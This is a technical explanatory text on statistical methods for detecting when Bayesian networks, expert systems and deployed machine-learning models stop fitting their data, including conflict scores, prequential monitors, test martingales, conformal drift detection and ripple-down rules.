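If Holmes's model is correct, he should see a conflict score of 4.5 or higher at most $2^{-4.5}$, or about 4.4 percent, of the time. For MUNIN's score of 23.3, the limit is one in ten million. A designer who will accept false alarms in 1 percent of the cases that the model handles correctly can set the threshold at 6.6, or at 10 for 0.1 percent. Unlike thresholds for the ratio to expected probability, these thresholds don't depend on the number of findings.

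The limit holds only if the designer chooses the straw model before seeing the findings. As Laskey points out, anyone can build a model afterwards that predicts the data exactly, and with many findings this "20-20 hindsight" model would get an enormous score. Testing several rivals separately also weakens the limit, since ten rivals could cause ten times as many false alarms as one. The designer can avoid this by averaging the ten into a single straw model, whose score is at most 3.3 points below the best rival's.

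### Failures the score misses

The theorem limits false alarms but does not establish how often the score will be high when the model is wrong. In the extreme case, a straw model identical to the main model always gives a score of 0, so it never raises a false alarm or detects a failure. Like the surprise index, the limit is not the probability that the model is correct.

The conflict measure can miss a disease that the model leaves out, as it does for the clinic's patient with the rash, joint pain and swollen glands. Averaged over the two diseases, the separate probabilities of these symptoms are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.03, and their product is 0.000108. Their joint probability in the model is 0.000204. The score is therefore −0.9, which indicates no conflict. All three symptoms are rare with A but rarer with B, so a rash points to A and makes joint pain a little more likely. If the doctor also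 records that the patient has no cough, which is unusual for A, the score becomes positive, at 0.3. However, a correct model could produce a score that high in up to 80 percent of cases.

A different straw model, which treats every symptom as a fair coin toss, works better here. It gives any combination of three symptoms a probability of one in eight. The table compares this rival with the independence model for the patient with the rash, and makes similar comparisons for Laskey's coin, which lands heads 90 percent of the time in the main model.

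| Findings | Straw model | Score | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash, joint pain, swollen glands | Independent symptoms | −0.9 | None |
| Rash, joint pain, swollen glands | Each symptom a coin toss | 9.3 | 0.16% |
| Five tails in ten tosses | Independent tosses | 0 | None |
| Five tails in ten tosses | A fair coin | 7.4 | 0.6% |
| A hundred heads in a row | Independent tosses | 0 | None |
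| A hundred heads in a row | A coin that always lands heads | 15.2 | 0.003% |

For the patient with the cough, headache and fever, the coin-toss rival scores −0.6, so it separates the two patients. The independence rival doesn't help with the weighted coin, because the main model already treats the tosses as independent and the score is always 0. With a suitable rival, the test easily flags the hundred heads in a row, which the surprise index missed.

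Each of these rivals can give misleading results. In a program that records a hundred symptoms, most patients have only a few. The coin-toss rival predicts about fifty, so it would fit almost every patient much worse than the main model does, even a patient with three symptoms of an unlisted disease. The limit also assumes that the clinic would have recorded the three symptoms as absent if the patient had not had them. If a doctor enters only the symptoms that are present, patients the model handles correctly will get high scores. A patient with A who happens to have the same three symptoms also scores 9.3.

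### Choosing a straw model

Laskey advises modellers to consider when their model might not apply and how its predictions would then go wrong, and to build an easily computed rival that captures some of this. She uses this reasoning to explain the independence model, which treats findings as independent of one another. A diagnostic program uses its findings because they depend on the disease, and therefore on one another. When the independence model fits better than the program's own model, the combination of findings is probably not characteristic of any disease the program covers.

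Kim and Valtorta's *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (2013, first presented in 1995) describes a program that builds a more detailed rival automatically. An expert only has to mark which variables are diagnoses and which are evidence. The program removes all the others, such as age and weight, then draws an arrow from every diagnosis to every piece of evidence and treats the diagnoses as independent of one another. The result is a bipartite network, which has two layers, with arrows running only from one to the other. The program fills in the new network's tables by running calculations on the original network.

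Their example is a fictitious network for breast and liver cancer. Breast cancer is much more common in women. Men drink more, which gives them more liver cancer, and liver cancer is associated with diabetes. A lump that a doctor can feel therefore suggests that the patient is a woman, while diabetes suggests a man. Under the network's probability tables, 2.8 percent of patients have both cancers, compared with 4.9 percent if the cancers were independent. The bipartite rival leaves out gender, age and alcohol, so it can't account for why the cancers occur together less often than they would if they were independent.

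For a patient with a lump and diabetes, both rivals fit slightly better than the main model. They disagree when an X-ray is positive too:

| Findings | Score against independent findings | Score against the bipartite network |
|---|---|---|
| Lump and diabetes | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Lump, diabetes and positive X-ray | −0.77 | 0.51 |

In the bottom row, the findings have a probability of 0.0388 under the main model, compared with 0.0227 if they were independent and 0.0551 under the bipartite network. Either cancer can cause a positive X-ray, so the X-ray agrees with both the lump and the diabetes. In the independence score, this agreement outweighs the conflict between the lump and the diabetes. The bipartite network contains the same links between cancers and X-rays, so those links give the main model no advantage over it.

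The example explains the mechanism well but is weak evidence of a failure. By Laskey's theorem, a correct model could produce a score of 0.51 in up to 70 percent of cases. The main model also gives these findings a probability of almost 4 percent, so it may cover this patient, who may just be slightly unusual. Kim and Valtorta say that a positive score does not necessarily mean the model is bad. They tested their program on several examples and called for trials on more realistic networks. Size may be an obstacle, because each piece of evidence needs a table with an entry for every combination of diagnoses. With 20 possible diseases, each symptom would need more than a million entries.

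Laskey's remaining straw model uses rebuttals, the listed exceptions that would defeat a step in the program's reasoning. Modelling each exception in detail could make the network too complex to compute. She suggests assuming instead that an exception breaks the link between a variable and its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it, so that the variable has a fixed distribution whatever state its parents are in.

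Suppose Holmes can see a burglar on a camera and knows there has been no earthquake, but his alarm is silent. With the probabilities used earlier, a working alarm stays silent during a burglary about 5 percent of the time. Suppose a disconnected alarm is silent 99 percent of the time, with or without a burglar. The silence is then about 20 times as probable if the alarm is disconnected. If Holmes had given disconnection a prior probability of 1 percent, the silence raises it to about 17 percent.

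Usually the program is not certain about the variable or its parents, so it has to average this ratio over their possible values. If $x$ is a value of the variable and $u$ a combination of values for its parents, the likelihood ratio for a broken link is

$$\sum_{x,\,u} P^a(x, u \mid e)\, \frac{P^s(x \mid \text{broken})}{P^a(x \mid u)}$$

The ratio is large when the findings make both $x$ and $u$ probable, although $x$ should seldom occur with $u$ in the model. The formula is exact if only one link can break, and a close approximation if the other links are probably intact. Unlike a score for the whole network, the ratio shows which step in the reasoning to re-examine. But Laskey found that computing the ratio generally takes about as much work as adding the exception to the network. Adding an exception for every variable would double the number of nodes. A program can save effort by selecting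 in advance the combinations of $x$ and $u$ with the largest ratios and watching only those.

### Alerts in power plants

A Danish energy consortium provided a larger trial of the conflict measure than MUNIN had. *Alert Systems for production Plants* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2005) describes the project, which aimed to warn the operators of a coal-fired power station when something unusual was happening. The engineers could not list the possible faults or say how each would affect the sensors, and faults were too rare to learn from statistics. Nielsen and Jensen therefore built a network of normal operation only, learned from 9,600 snapshots of 87 readings, with each reading sorted into one of three ranges. Because every variable has a reading, the joint probability is a product of table entries, so a computer can calculate the conflict as the data arrive.

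The researchers analysed recordings of two faults before the engineers told them what had happened. In one recording, the conflict became positive at observation 1,136 and stayed positive. The engineers then said that a pipe carrying coal into the plant had clogged between observations 1,100 and 1,144. To locate the cause, the program repeatedly dropped the reading whose removal most reduced the conflict. It identified the sensor for the coal's water content. The program could not have identified the clogged pipe because there was no sensor there, but the engineers also concluded from their own analysis that the water reading best explained the discrepancy.

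The other recording came from a plant with a faulty temperature sensor. The conflict was positive from the start, and the engineers confirmed that the fault had begun before the recording. After observation 600 the program picked out six signals. Four were relevant, and the other two were set-points, which are the control system's target values rather than sensor readings.

The conflict score stayed negative even when Nielsen and Jensen introduced leaks, worn pumps and other faults into a simulated oil facility with 140 sensors. The sensors agree so strongly in normal operation that a few contradictory readings do not bring the total above zero. For example, if two groups of sensors each have an internal score of −20 and the conflict between them is 8, the total is −32. Large faults caused visible jumps in the score, but small ones were harder to see. Nielsen and Jensen left automatic detection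 of these jumps to future research and began looking for other straw models.

The measure's local scores already provided one alternative. The local conflict of 8 in this example compares the main model with a rival that keeps the correlations within each group and drops only those between groups. This is also a straw-model score, so a correct model would produce one that high at most 0.4 percent of the time. The designer would have to choose the groups in advance or accept more false alarms from trying many.

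In a plant that is checked every second, the theorem allows up to 84 false alarms a day with a threshold of 10. That limit assumes that the network describes normal operation perfectly, but a network learned from 9,600 snapshots only approximates it. An operator may learn more from how scores accumulate over many readings than from any single reading.

### Conflict between sources of evidence

Statisticians who combine many studies in one network want to know which studies disagree. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, by Presanis and colleagues, uses node-splitting, which splits a variable into two copies, to find these conflicts. This resembles breaking a link, because the evidence behind each copy may then be about a different quantity.

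In one example, 12 sources provide information about HIV among pregnant women in Britain. Some measure a quantity directly, and others inform it only through the model's equations. Two studies clearly conflicted with the rest. One found that 12 of 882 women had injected drugs in the previous five years, and the other found that 10 of 473 women who injected drugs had HIV. The test cannot show whether the fault lies in these studies or in the assumptions connecting them to the others.

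Weak evidence can hide a conflict. In a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic, Presanis and colleagues compared infection estimates based on antibodies in blood samples with estimates from a health agency that probably undercounted cases. The two conflicted for children but not for adults, because there were so few adult blood samples that almost any estimate would have been compatible with them. A later paper, *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017), tests several splits of the evidence together to allow for the number of comparisons. In its HIV example, no other evidence gave independent information about the quantities one source measured, so checks of this kind would miss even a serious error in that source.

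### Monitoring another program

The conflict measure can also compare a Bayesian network with the output of a different system. Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, consider a hospital that uses an AI system whose workings it cannot inspect. The system may be generally accurate but give advice that is unacceptable under the hospital's protocols or for a particular patient. Experts build a network that represents what is acceptable, including circumstances the AI system does not take into account. A monitor then compares each input and output with the network.

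The original measure would also raise an alarm when a patient's symptoms conflicted with one another, which is not the AI system's fault. Onnes and colleagues subtract that part. For an input $i$, an output $o$ and a context $c$, such as the patient's age, this leaves

$$\text{IOconfl}(o, i \mid c) = \log \frac{P(o \mid c)\,P(i \mid c)}{P(o, i \mid c)}$$

The score is positive whenever the input makes the output less likely, even if that output is still the best answer. The follow-up paper, *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023), therefore replaces the threshold of zero with $\log\big(r \times P(o \mid c)\big)$, where $r$ is the number of possible outputs. This rule is sensible, but it removes the straw model, because $P(o \mid c)$ appears in both the score and the threshold and cancels. The monitor then raises an alarm exactly when $P(o \mid i,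 c)$ is below $1/r$. With four possible diagnoses, it would flag any diagnosis that the network gave less than a 25 percent chance.

Onnes and colleagues tried the methods on CHILD, a network for heart disease in newborn babies that specialists at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had helped to build. The AI system was the same network with the baby's age and any shortage of oxygen at birth left out. They tested 40 sets of symptoms in six contexts each, or 240 cases. The original conflict measure flagged 28, the new measure flagged 12 with a threshold of zero, and the new threshold reduced that to five. Only one case was flagged by all three methods. For one set of symptoms, the new threshold flagged a diagnosis of Fallot's heart defect only in babies under three days old who had been short of oxygen. The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal, but the experiment can't show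 which is best because nobody had established which of the 240 diagnoses were unacceptable.

A monitor of this kind is itself a fixed model, so an alarm may mean that the AI system has given bad advice, or that the patient is outside the scope of the experts' network. Building a good network for each setting is also a large task. Onnes and colleagues, with Roel Dobbe, turned to it next in a paper on constructing Bayesian networks, which Utrecht University dates to January 2025. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) extends the general approach to language models, proposing Bayesian networks as transparent layers that structure a model's reasoning from the start instead of explaining its answers afterwards.

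## Scoring the model's predictions over many cases

Suppose the clinic's program gives a patient a 90 percent chance of having disease A, and the patient turns out not to have it. The doctor learns almost nothing, because correct forecasts of 90 percent fail one time in ten. But if six of 20 such forecasts fail, the doctor has good reason to distrust the program's figures, even if none of the 20 patients had unusual findings. Checking many cases can therefore reveal a fault that no single case shows. However, someone first has to find out what was really wrong with each patient, and by then the warning is too late for most of them.

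### The logarithmic score

To add up evidence over many cases, statisticians give each forecast a penalty. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the outcome that occurred:

$$S_i = -\log p_i(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome of case $i$ and $p_i$ is the program's forecast for it. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 90 percent receives a penalty of 0.11 if it comes true and 2.30 if it doesn't. The score is "proper", which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe.

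In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a model only by the forecasts it makes before each outcome is known. He called this prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". The program forecasts the first case, receives the outcome, updates its probabilities if its design allows, and then forecasts the next case. Each case tests the model before it can influence the model, which avoids the double use of data that critics found in posterior predictive checks. Multiplying the probabilities the program gave to the successive outcomes gives the probability of the whole series, so a program that learns by Bayes' rule gets the same total penalty whatever order the cases come in.

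Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, compare the total penalty with the total that the model itself predicts. If the forecast for case $i$ is right, its penalty has an expected value $E_i$ and a variance $V_i$:

$$E_i = -\sum_k p_i(y_k)\log p_i(y_k), \qquad V_i = \sum_k p_i(y_k)\log^2 p_i(y_k) - E_i^2$$

The standardised monitor is the total score minus the total expected score, divided by the square root of the summed variances:

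$$Z_N = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^N S_i - \sum_{i=1}^N E_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^N V_i}}$$

When the model is right and there are enough cases, $Z_N$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it should lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 percent of the time.

A forecast of 90 percent has an expected penalty of 0.325 and a variance of 0.435. Over 20 such forecasts, the expected total is 6.5 and the square root of the summed variances is 2.95. If 14 come true and six fail, the actual total is 15.3, and $Z$ is (15.3 − 6.5) / 2.95, or about 3.0, well beyond the usual limit. The normal approximation is rather rough with only 20 cases. It puts the chance of a value this high at about 0.1 percent, while the exact chance of six or more failures is 1.1 percent. A large negative $Z$ means that likely outcomes happen more often than the program forecasts, so its probabilities are too cautious.

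The monitor can't detect anything wrong with a program that always forecasts 50 percent for a yes-or-no outcome. The penalty is 0.69 whatever happens, so the total always equals the expected total, even if the answer is "yes" every time. (The variance is zero, so $Z$ is undefined.) Spiegelhalter and colleagues also describe a relative test that can detect this problem by comparing the program's forecasts with a reference set. After 20 "yes" outcomes, a reference that always forecast 90 percent would have a total penalty of 2.1, against 13.9 for the program. The difference between the totals is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the reference is a straw model tested over a series of cases instead of one.

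### Global, node and parent-child monitors

A high total shows that something is wrong but not where. *Sequential model criticism in probabilistic expert systems* (Cowell, Dawid and Spiegelhalter, 1993) developed a range of monitors for Bayesian networks, which uncovered both wrong links and wrong probabilities in a simulation study.

The global monitor scores all the findings in a case together, using the joint probability that the network's software already computes. It is mainly useful for comparing two networks on the same cases, because its expected value usually takes a lot of work to compute.

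A node monitor scores the program's forecasts of one variable and has two versions. The marginal version scores the forecast the program would make before seeing any other findings from the case, so it reveals a wrong overall frequency. The conditional version scores the forecast given all the other findings, so it is better at revealing wrong connections between the variable and the rest of the network.

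The parent-child monitor is narrower still. It scores a variable only in cases where the variable's parents have one particular combination of values, so it tests a single row of that variable's probability table. It works only when the program has observed both the variable and its parents.

*Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs* shows how an investigator can use monitors in sequence. In a network of four variables about childhood illness in New Zealand, the marginal and conditional monitors for one variable were outside the limits, at 2.95 and 2.45, while those for the other three were within them. Parent-child monitors then showed that the poor fit came from households with low values for both of that variable's parent variables.

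The monitors are still in use. *An Implementation of Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson, 2023) documents a free package for the statistical language R that includes them. The package's help page, *Sequential node monitors*, defines each forecast as using only earlier cases, but the code published with it fits the network to data that include the case it is about to score. This breaks the prequential rule and makes the network look better than it is, especially over the first few cases.

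### Heart disease in newborn babies

Spiegelhalter and colleagues tried the monitors on CHILD, the network for heart disease in newborns that Onnes and colleagues used thirty years later. Doctors at Great Ormond Street Hospital had to make a preliminary diagnosis from what a paediatrician at another hospital told them by telephone. CHILD has 20 variables, including the disease, which has six possible values. An expert estimated 230 probabilities and gave ranges of uncertainty for them. Spiegelhalter and colleagues converted the ranges into counts of imaginary past patients, so that the program could learn by adding real patients to the counts. They had 168 real cases from 1988 and 1989.

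Thirty-one of these babies had suffered a shortage of oxygen at birth. The expert's figures implied that about six of the 31 would have persistent foetal circulation and about eight would have Fallot's heart defect. The actual numbers were 19 and one. The parent-child monitor for these babies kept rising when the program kept the expert's probabilities fixed, but eventually settled near zero when the program learned from each case.

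A standard test of the counts against the expert's estimates gives a chi-squared value of 54, which would be overwhelming evidence against the estimates. But the expert's ranges were so wide that the estimates carried only as much weight as data from about four patients. After allowing for this, Spiegelhalter and colleagues got a value of 8.07, which could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.17). The estimates were far off, but the expert had expressed little confidence in them, and a program that stores only the estimates can't take that into account.

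With fixed probabilities, the marginal monitor for the disease node was 5.93, but the conditional monitor was 1.39. The network had the wrong overall frequencies for the diseases, yet its forecasts of a baby's disease from the other findings were within the normal limits. For the report on carbon dioxide in the blood, the conditional monitor was −5.10, a sign that the network's forecasts were too cautious. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend correcting the probabilities at the top of a network first, because errors there can affect the marginal monitors of every node below.

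They then compared four models. Two had CHILD's structure. The other two were naive networks, which had the simpler structure of the clinic's program, with the disease pointing directly to every finding. One of the naive networks began with reference probabilities that contained no expert opinion. CHILD with learning scored best on the global monitors. Its advantage passed a conventional threshold for "decisive" evidence after 11 cases against the naive network, and became clear after about 25 against the version of CHILD with fixed probabilities. By about the 52nd case, even the naive network with expert probabilities had overtaken the fixed version of CHILD.

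The table shows how well each model predicted the disease from the other findings. The middle column is a geometric mean.

| Model | Total penalty for the disease | Mean probability given to the true disease | Correct diagnoses out of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILD, expert probabilities, learning | 156.3 | 0.40 | 110 |
| CHILD, expert probabilities, fixed | 197.4 | 0.31 | 99 |
| Naive network, expert probabilities, learning | 172.4 | 0.36 | 113 |
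| Naive network, reference probabilities, learning | 176.4 | 0.35 | 111 |

The fixed model did worst on every measure, but the model with the best score did not make the most correct diagnoses. Spiegelhalter and colleagues attribute this mainly to CHILD's cautious probabilities, which kept the findings from moving rarer diseases into first place. A simple diagnostic algorithm developed earlier for the hospital got 132 cases right, compared with 114 for the hospital's own doctors and 76 for the referring paediatricians. Comparing models can show which fits best, but all of them may be worse than a method outside the comparison.

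### Laskey's test and wrong structure

In a paper first presented in 1992, Laskey developed a similar test for a model whose probabilities stay fixed. If $Y_i$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to case $i$, and $\bar{Y}$ is the average over $n$ cases, then

$$W = \frac{\bar{Y} - \mu_p}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \mu_p = \sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $\mu_p$ is the average that the model predicts and $s$ is the standard deviation of the $Y_i$ in the data. Because $Y$ is a logarithm without the minus sign, surprising data make $W$ negative.

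Laskey's method differs from the prequential monitor mainly in estimating the spread from the data instead of taking it from the model. In the example of 20 forecasts with six failures, the outcomes vary more than the model predicts, so the estimated spread is larger than the model's. $W$ is therefore −1.90, just inside the usual limit, while the prequential monitor gave 3.0 for the same data.

$W$ can detect wrong probabilities but may miss wrong links. Suppose a rash and joint pain each occur in 20 percent of a clinic's patients, and 15 percent have both. A network with no link between the two symptoms, fitted to these data, estimates both 20 percent rates correctly but predicts that only 4 percent of patients have both symptoms. Its average logarithmic score is still −1.0008, exactly the value it predicts, because the score is a sum of one term for each symptom and the network has the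 right frequency for each. Laskey shows that, in general, when the probabilities are maximum-likelihood estimates, the average score approaches its predicted value as the data accumulate, whether or not the structure is correct.

Her remedy is to repeat the test within subgroups. For each value of each variable, the program selects the cases with that value and scores the other variables using the network's probabilities given that value. Among patients with a rash, the network still predicts joint pain in 20 percent, but 75 percent have it. With 100 patients, 20 of whom have a rash, the conditional $W$ is about −5.5. A result like this suggests that the network may need a link between the rash and another variable, but it doesn't identify which one.

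A network with 20 variables, each with three values, needs 60 tests. At the 5 percent level, even a correct model would fail three of them on average, and if the tests were independent, it would have a 95 percent chance of failing at least one. Laskey derived the distribution of each test separately but not of all of them together, so she recommends treating the pattern of results as a rough guide to where the model might be wrong.

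When data are missing, a program can replace the missing part of a score with its expected value, but if different cases lack different findings, Laskey's theory no longer gives a distribution for $W$. This would have happened with CHILD, where only 45 of the 168 cases had a reading for oxygen in the lower body. The prequential node monitor skips a variable when its value is missing. Variables that nobody can observe, such as a student's underlying skills, are harder to check. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* developed indices for finding missing variables, wrong links and wrong priors among them, and reported promising results.

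### Monitors that can be read at any time

The limit of 1.96 assumes that someone checks the monitor once, after a number of cases chosen in advance. If a hospital checks it after every case, the monitor has many chances to cross the limit even when the model is correct. In the CHILD data, the parent-child monitor for babies short of oxygen at birth reached 2.25 after two cases. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that anyone who tests a model every day at the 5 percent level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year.

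Test martingales avoid this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on each case, at odds that would be fair if the model were right. Each bet multiplies the money by a payoff that is never negative and whose expected value under the model is at most 1. Statisticians call such a payoff an e-value. If $e_i$ is the payoff on case $i$, the bettor's wealth after $n$ cases is

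$$M_n = e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_n$$

If the model is right, nobody can expect to get rich this way. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, makes this precise:

$$P\big(M_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\big) \le \alpha$$

A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of giving a false alarm, however long it runs. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) adds that this limit holds regardless of why the monitoring stops.

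In the example of 20 forecasts of 90 percent, a bettor who thinks the true rate is 70 percent can use the ratio of the two probabilities as the payoff. Each forecast that comes true multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, and each one that fails multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.1, or 3. If the model is right, the expected payoff is 0.9 × (0.7 / 0.9) + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the bet is fair. After 14 successes and six failures, the bettor has 21.6 times the starting wealth, which is enough for an alarm. This multiple is also the likelihood ratio between a 70 percent straw model and the model being tested, so Ville's inequality extends the single-case limit on straw-model scores to a whole series.

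The bettor in this example guessed a lucky rate. A bet on 80 percent would have ended with 12.3, and a bet on 50 percent with only 4.2. Designers therefore often divide the starting money among several bets, which preserves the limit on false alarms, just as averaging several straw models does. Betting can also expose the program that always forecasts 50 percent. If every answer is "yes", a bettor who chooses 90 percent multiplies the money by 1.8 each time and passes 20 on the sixth case.

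*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models that give a range of probabilities instead of one. In its example, an agent moves left or right along a line, and its model gives each move a 65 to 85 percent chance of success. An unmodelled wind makes the true chance 95 percent to the right and 55 percent to the left. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, it succeeds 75 percent of the time overall, so a monitor that only scored forecasts of 75 percent would not detect the mismatch.

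A bettor who considers direction can exploit the difference. For moves to the right, Kurečka and colleagues suggest a payoff of 1.1 for success and 0.4 for failure. Under the model, the expected payoff is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 0.995, so the bet is fair for every probability in the model's range. In the wind, the expected payoff is 1.065, and the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 67 moves to the right. In tests on 925 monitoring problems, a monitor that averaged over many such bets detected faults faster than earlier methods and missed fewer of them. It still needs suitable features to bet on, so it would miss the wind if its designer had not thought to record direction.

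### Results on deployed models

To bet against a model in this way, the monitor needs probabilities for what will happen next, and many deployed machine-learning models don't supply reliable ones. Conformal test martingales instead score how strange each new case is and rank it among the earlier cases. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then each rank is equally likely too, and the monitor bets against that. The method tests whether something has changed, not whether the model fits. Farran's monitor, which applies the method to a model's forecast errors, would give no warning about a model that had been equally wrong since its first day.

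Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 artificial data streams that changed halfway through. It gave a false alarm in 3.8 percent of them and detected the change in the rest. The average delay was 77 cases when the change was sudden and affected everything, but 1,919 when it began in a small region and spread. An older detector called ADWIN, which lacks the monitor's guarantee for an unlimited stream, gave fewer false alarms (0.9 percent) and had shorter delays (27 and 115 cases). The guarantee should matter more on much longer streams, which Farran did not test.

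Slow detection can also weaken the evidence. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that cases arriving after a change gradually join the monitor's comparison group, so later cases begin to look normal.

Some changes don't need an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A shift towards younger patients might do no harm if the program's training data included plenty of them, but a new microbe that is especially severe in children would be harmful. The paper's monitor reweights the earlier cases to match the new mix of patients and raises an alarm only if the outcomes still don't fit. On three datasets with harmful changes, conformal monitors needed 115 to 192 cases on average to raise an alarm, while tests that tracked the model's errors directly, with the same limit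 on false alarms, needed 475 to 813.

For language models, checking whether answers are right is often the main expense. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, had a second model grade most of the answers and used a small number of correct labels to remove the bias in its grades. They tested this on a small question-answering model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. The model's average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for one that used only the correct labels. With a stronger grader, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450, still about 170 steps after the error rate passed the permitted level. False alarms stayed below the target.

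All such guarantees depend on their assumptions. Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem after finding that earlier versions omitted a necessary condition, although the error did not affect their experiments. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, found a more serious problem in practice. They used a conformal monitor to control a program that corrected forecasts of weather, electricity use, traffic and other series. With a 5 percent limit on false alarms, the monitor should have raised an alarm in about seven of 135 runs if the assumption of exchangeability held, but it did so in all 135. On artificial data that met the assumption, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs.

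Successive scores in the real data were not exchangeable, partly because each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next. The correcting program also altered the scores as it adapted. When Han and Qu ran the whole system on artificial data with no change in it, all 60 runs raised an alarm. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) likewise attributes dependence between scores to forecast errors, with overlap and adaptation making it worse. In the weather series, the program's automatic response to the alarms made one large error 12 times larger than it would have been without the monitor. Han and Qu recommend running the complete system on data with no change, and counting the alarms, before deploying such a monitor.

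## Rule-based systems that flag cases unlike those they have seen

Many expert systems produce no probabilities to score, but a rule-based program can keep a record of its earlier rules or cases and compare each new rule or case with that record. According to *On Recognizing Ignorance*, a survey in NASA's archive of technical reports, the aim is a program that quickly recognises when a problem is beyond its abilities and defers to another expert, who may be human.

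### Gaps in MYCIN's rules

TEIRESIAS was a program that helped experts add rules to MYCIN, the Stanford system that advised on infections. As Davis (1979) explains in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, it kept summaries of MYCIN's existing rules. Each summary covered the rules on one topic and recorded which conditions usually appeared in them and which tended to appear together. TEIRESIAS generated these summaries itself and updated them whenever the rules changed.

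To demonstrate TEIRESIAS, Davis deleted one of MYCIN's rules and ran a case that needed it. MYCIN wrongly listed *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a likely cause of the infection and missed two other bacteria. By questioning the expert, TEIRESIAS traced the first error to a missing rule about which family the organism belonged to. The expert then typed in a rule that the organism probably belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae if the infection was in the blood and the culture came from a normally sterile site.

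According to the summary, rules that included the site and type of infection usually also included where the organism had entered the body. TEIRESIAS flagged that the new rule lacked this condition and suggested the gastrointestinal tract as the point of entry, based on the patient's record. The expert accepted the suggestion, and all three errors disappeared.

This summary was based on only six rules, so a coincidence could easily look like a pattern. Davis acknowledges that TEIRESIAS could not always tell the two apart. If the existing rules were wrong, the program might also keep steering the expert in the wrong direction. However, the expert could refuse its suggestions, and turned down another one in the demonstration.

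An expert could also ask TEIRESIAS to suggest topics that needed more rules. It ranked its topics by the number and strength of their rules, and started with the weakest. It might report, for example, that it had only two rules for identifying enterococcus. But TEIRESIAS had no measure of how many rules a topic needed, which might be two or a hundred. Davis saw no easy way to work out from the stored rules alone what was missing. An attribute without a rule is not always a gap, because some attributes, such as a patient's name, cannot be deduced by any rule. TEIRESIAS also needed at least two rules to make a summary, so a disease with no rules would never have appeared on its list.

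TEIRESIAS compared rules with each other but never compared a patient with earlier patients. It looked for the missing rule only after an expert had noticed that MYCIN's answer was wrong.

### Ripple-down rules and prudence

With ripple-down rules, an expert normally builds the system by correcting it while it is in use. When the program reaches a wrong conclusion, the expert adds an exception to the rule responsible. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) explains that builders of earlier systems expected a long initial analysis to produce a complete model, and gave little thought to maintenance.

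The program stores the case that prompted each rule. It helps the expert write an exception by listing the differences between that case and the new one, and the expert chooses the ones that matter. The program checks the exception only after it has followed the same path to the faulty rule, so the correction cannot affect cases on other paths. Compton and colleagues point out that the correction could still change the conclusion for an earlier case on the same path if the program did not store that case.

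Their warning method, called prudence, keeps a record for each path. The record holds the values of every attribute, such as age or a hormone level, from cases that followed that path. For numbers, it holds only the lowest and highest values. A value outside the record triggers a warning. If the expert accepts the conclusion, the program adds the value to the record. If the expert rejects the conclusion and writes an exception, the exception starts with a record of that one case.

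Suppose a rule says that patients with high TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, have an underactive thyroid. Earlier patients on this path had TSH between 6 and 40, thyroxine (a hormone the thyroid makes) between 4 and 11, and ages between 30 and 75. The table shows the next four patients in order of arrival.

| TSH | Thyroxine | Age | Program's response | Pathologist's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
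| 15 | 8 | 52 | Underactive thyroid, no warning | None |
| 60 | 3 | 44 | Underactive thyroid, warning about TSH and thyroxine | Accepts the conclusion, so the ranges widen to 6–60 and 3–11 |
| 12 | 32 | 47 | Underactive thyroid, warning about thyroxine | Rejects the conclusion and adds an exception for high thyroxine, "possible pituitary tumour" |
| 14 | 35 | 39 | Possible pituitary tumour, warning about all three values | Accepts the conclusion, so the exception's ranges widen |

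The warning for the patient with a TSH of 60 was a false alarm, since very high TSH with very low thyroxine makes an underactive thyroid more certain. The warning for the 47-year-old was justified. An underactive thyroid makes too little thyroxine, so high levels of both hormones suggest another cause, such as a pituitary tumour that produces TSH.

The method could also catch the error in the old story about an expert system that diagnoses a man as pregnant. If every earlier patient on the path to "pregnant" was a woman, "male" is a new value and triggers a warning. This works only if the program records attributes that its rules do not use. Compton and colleagues therefore record all attributes except those, such as identification numbers, that would trigger a warning every time.

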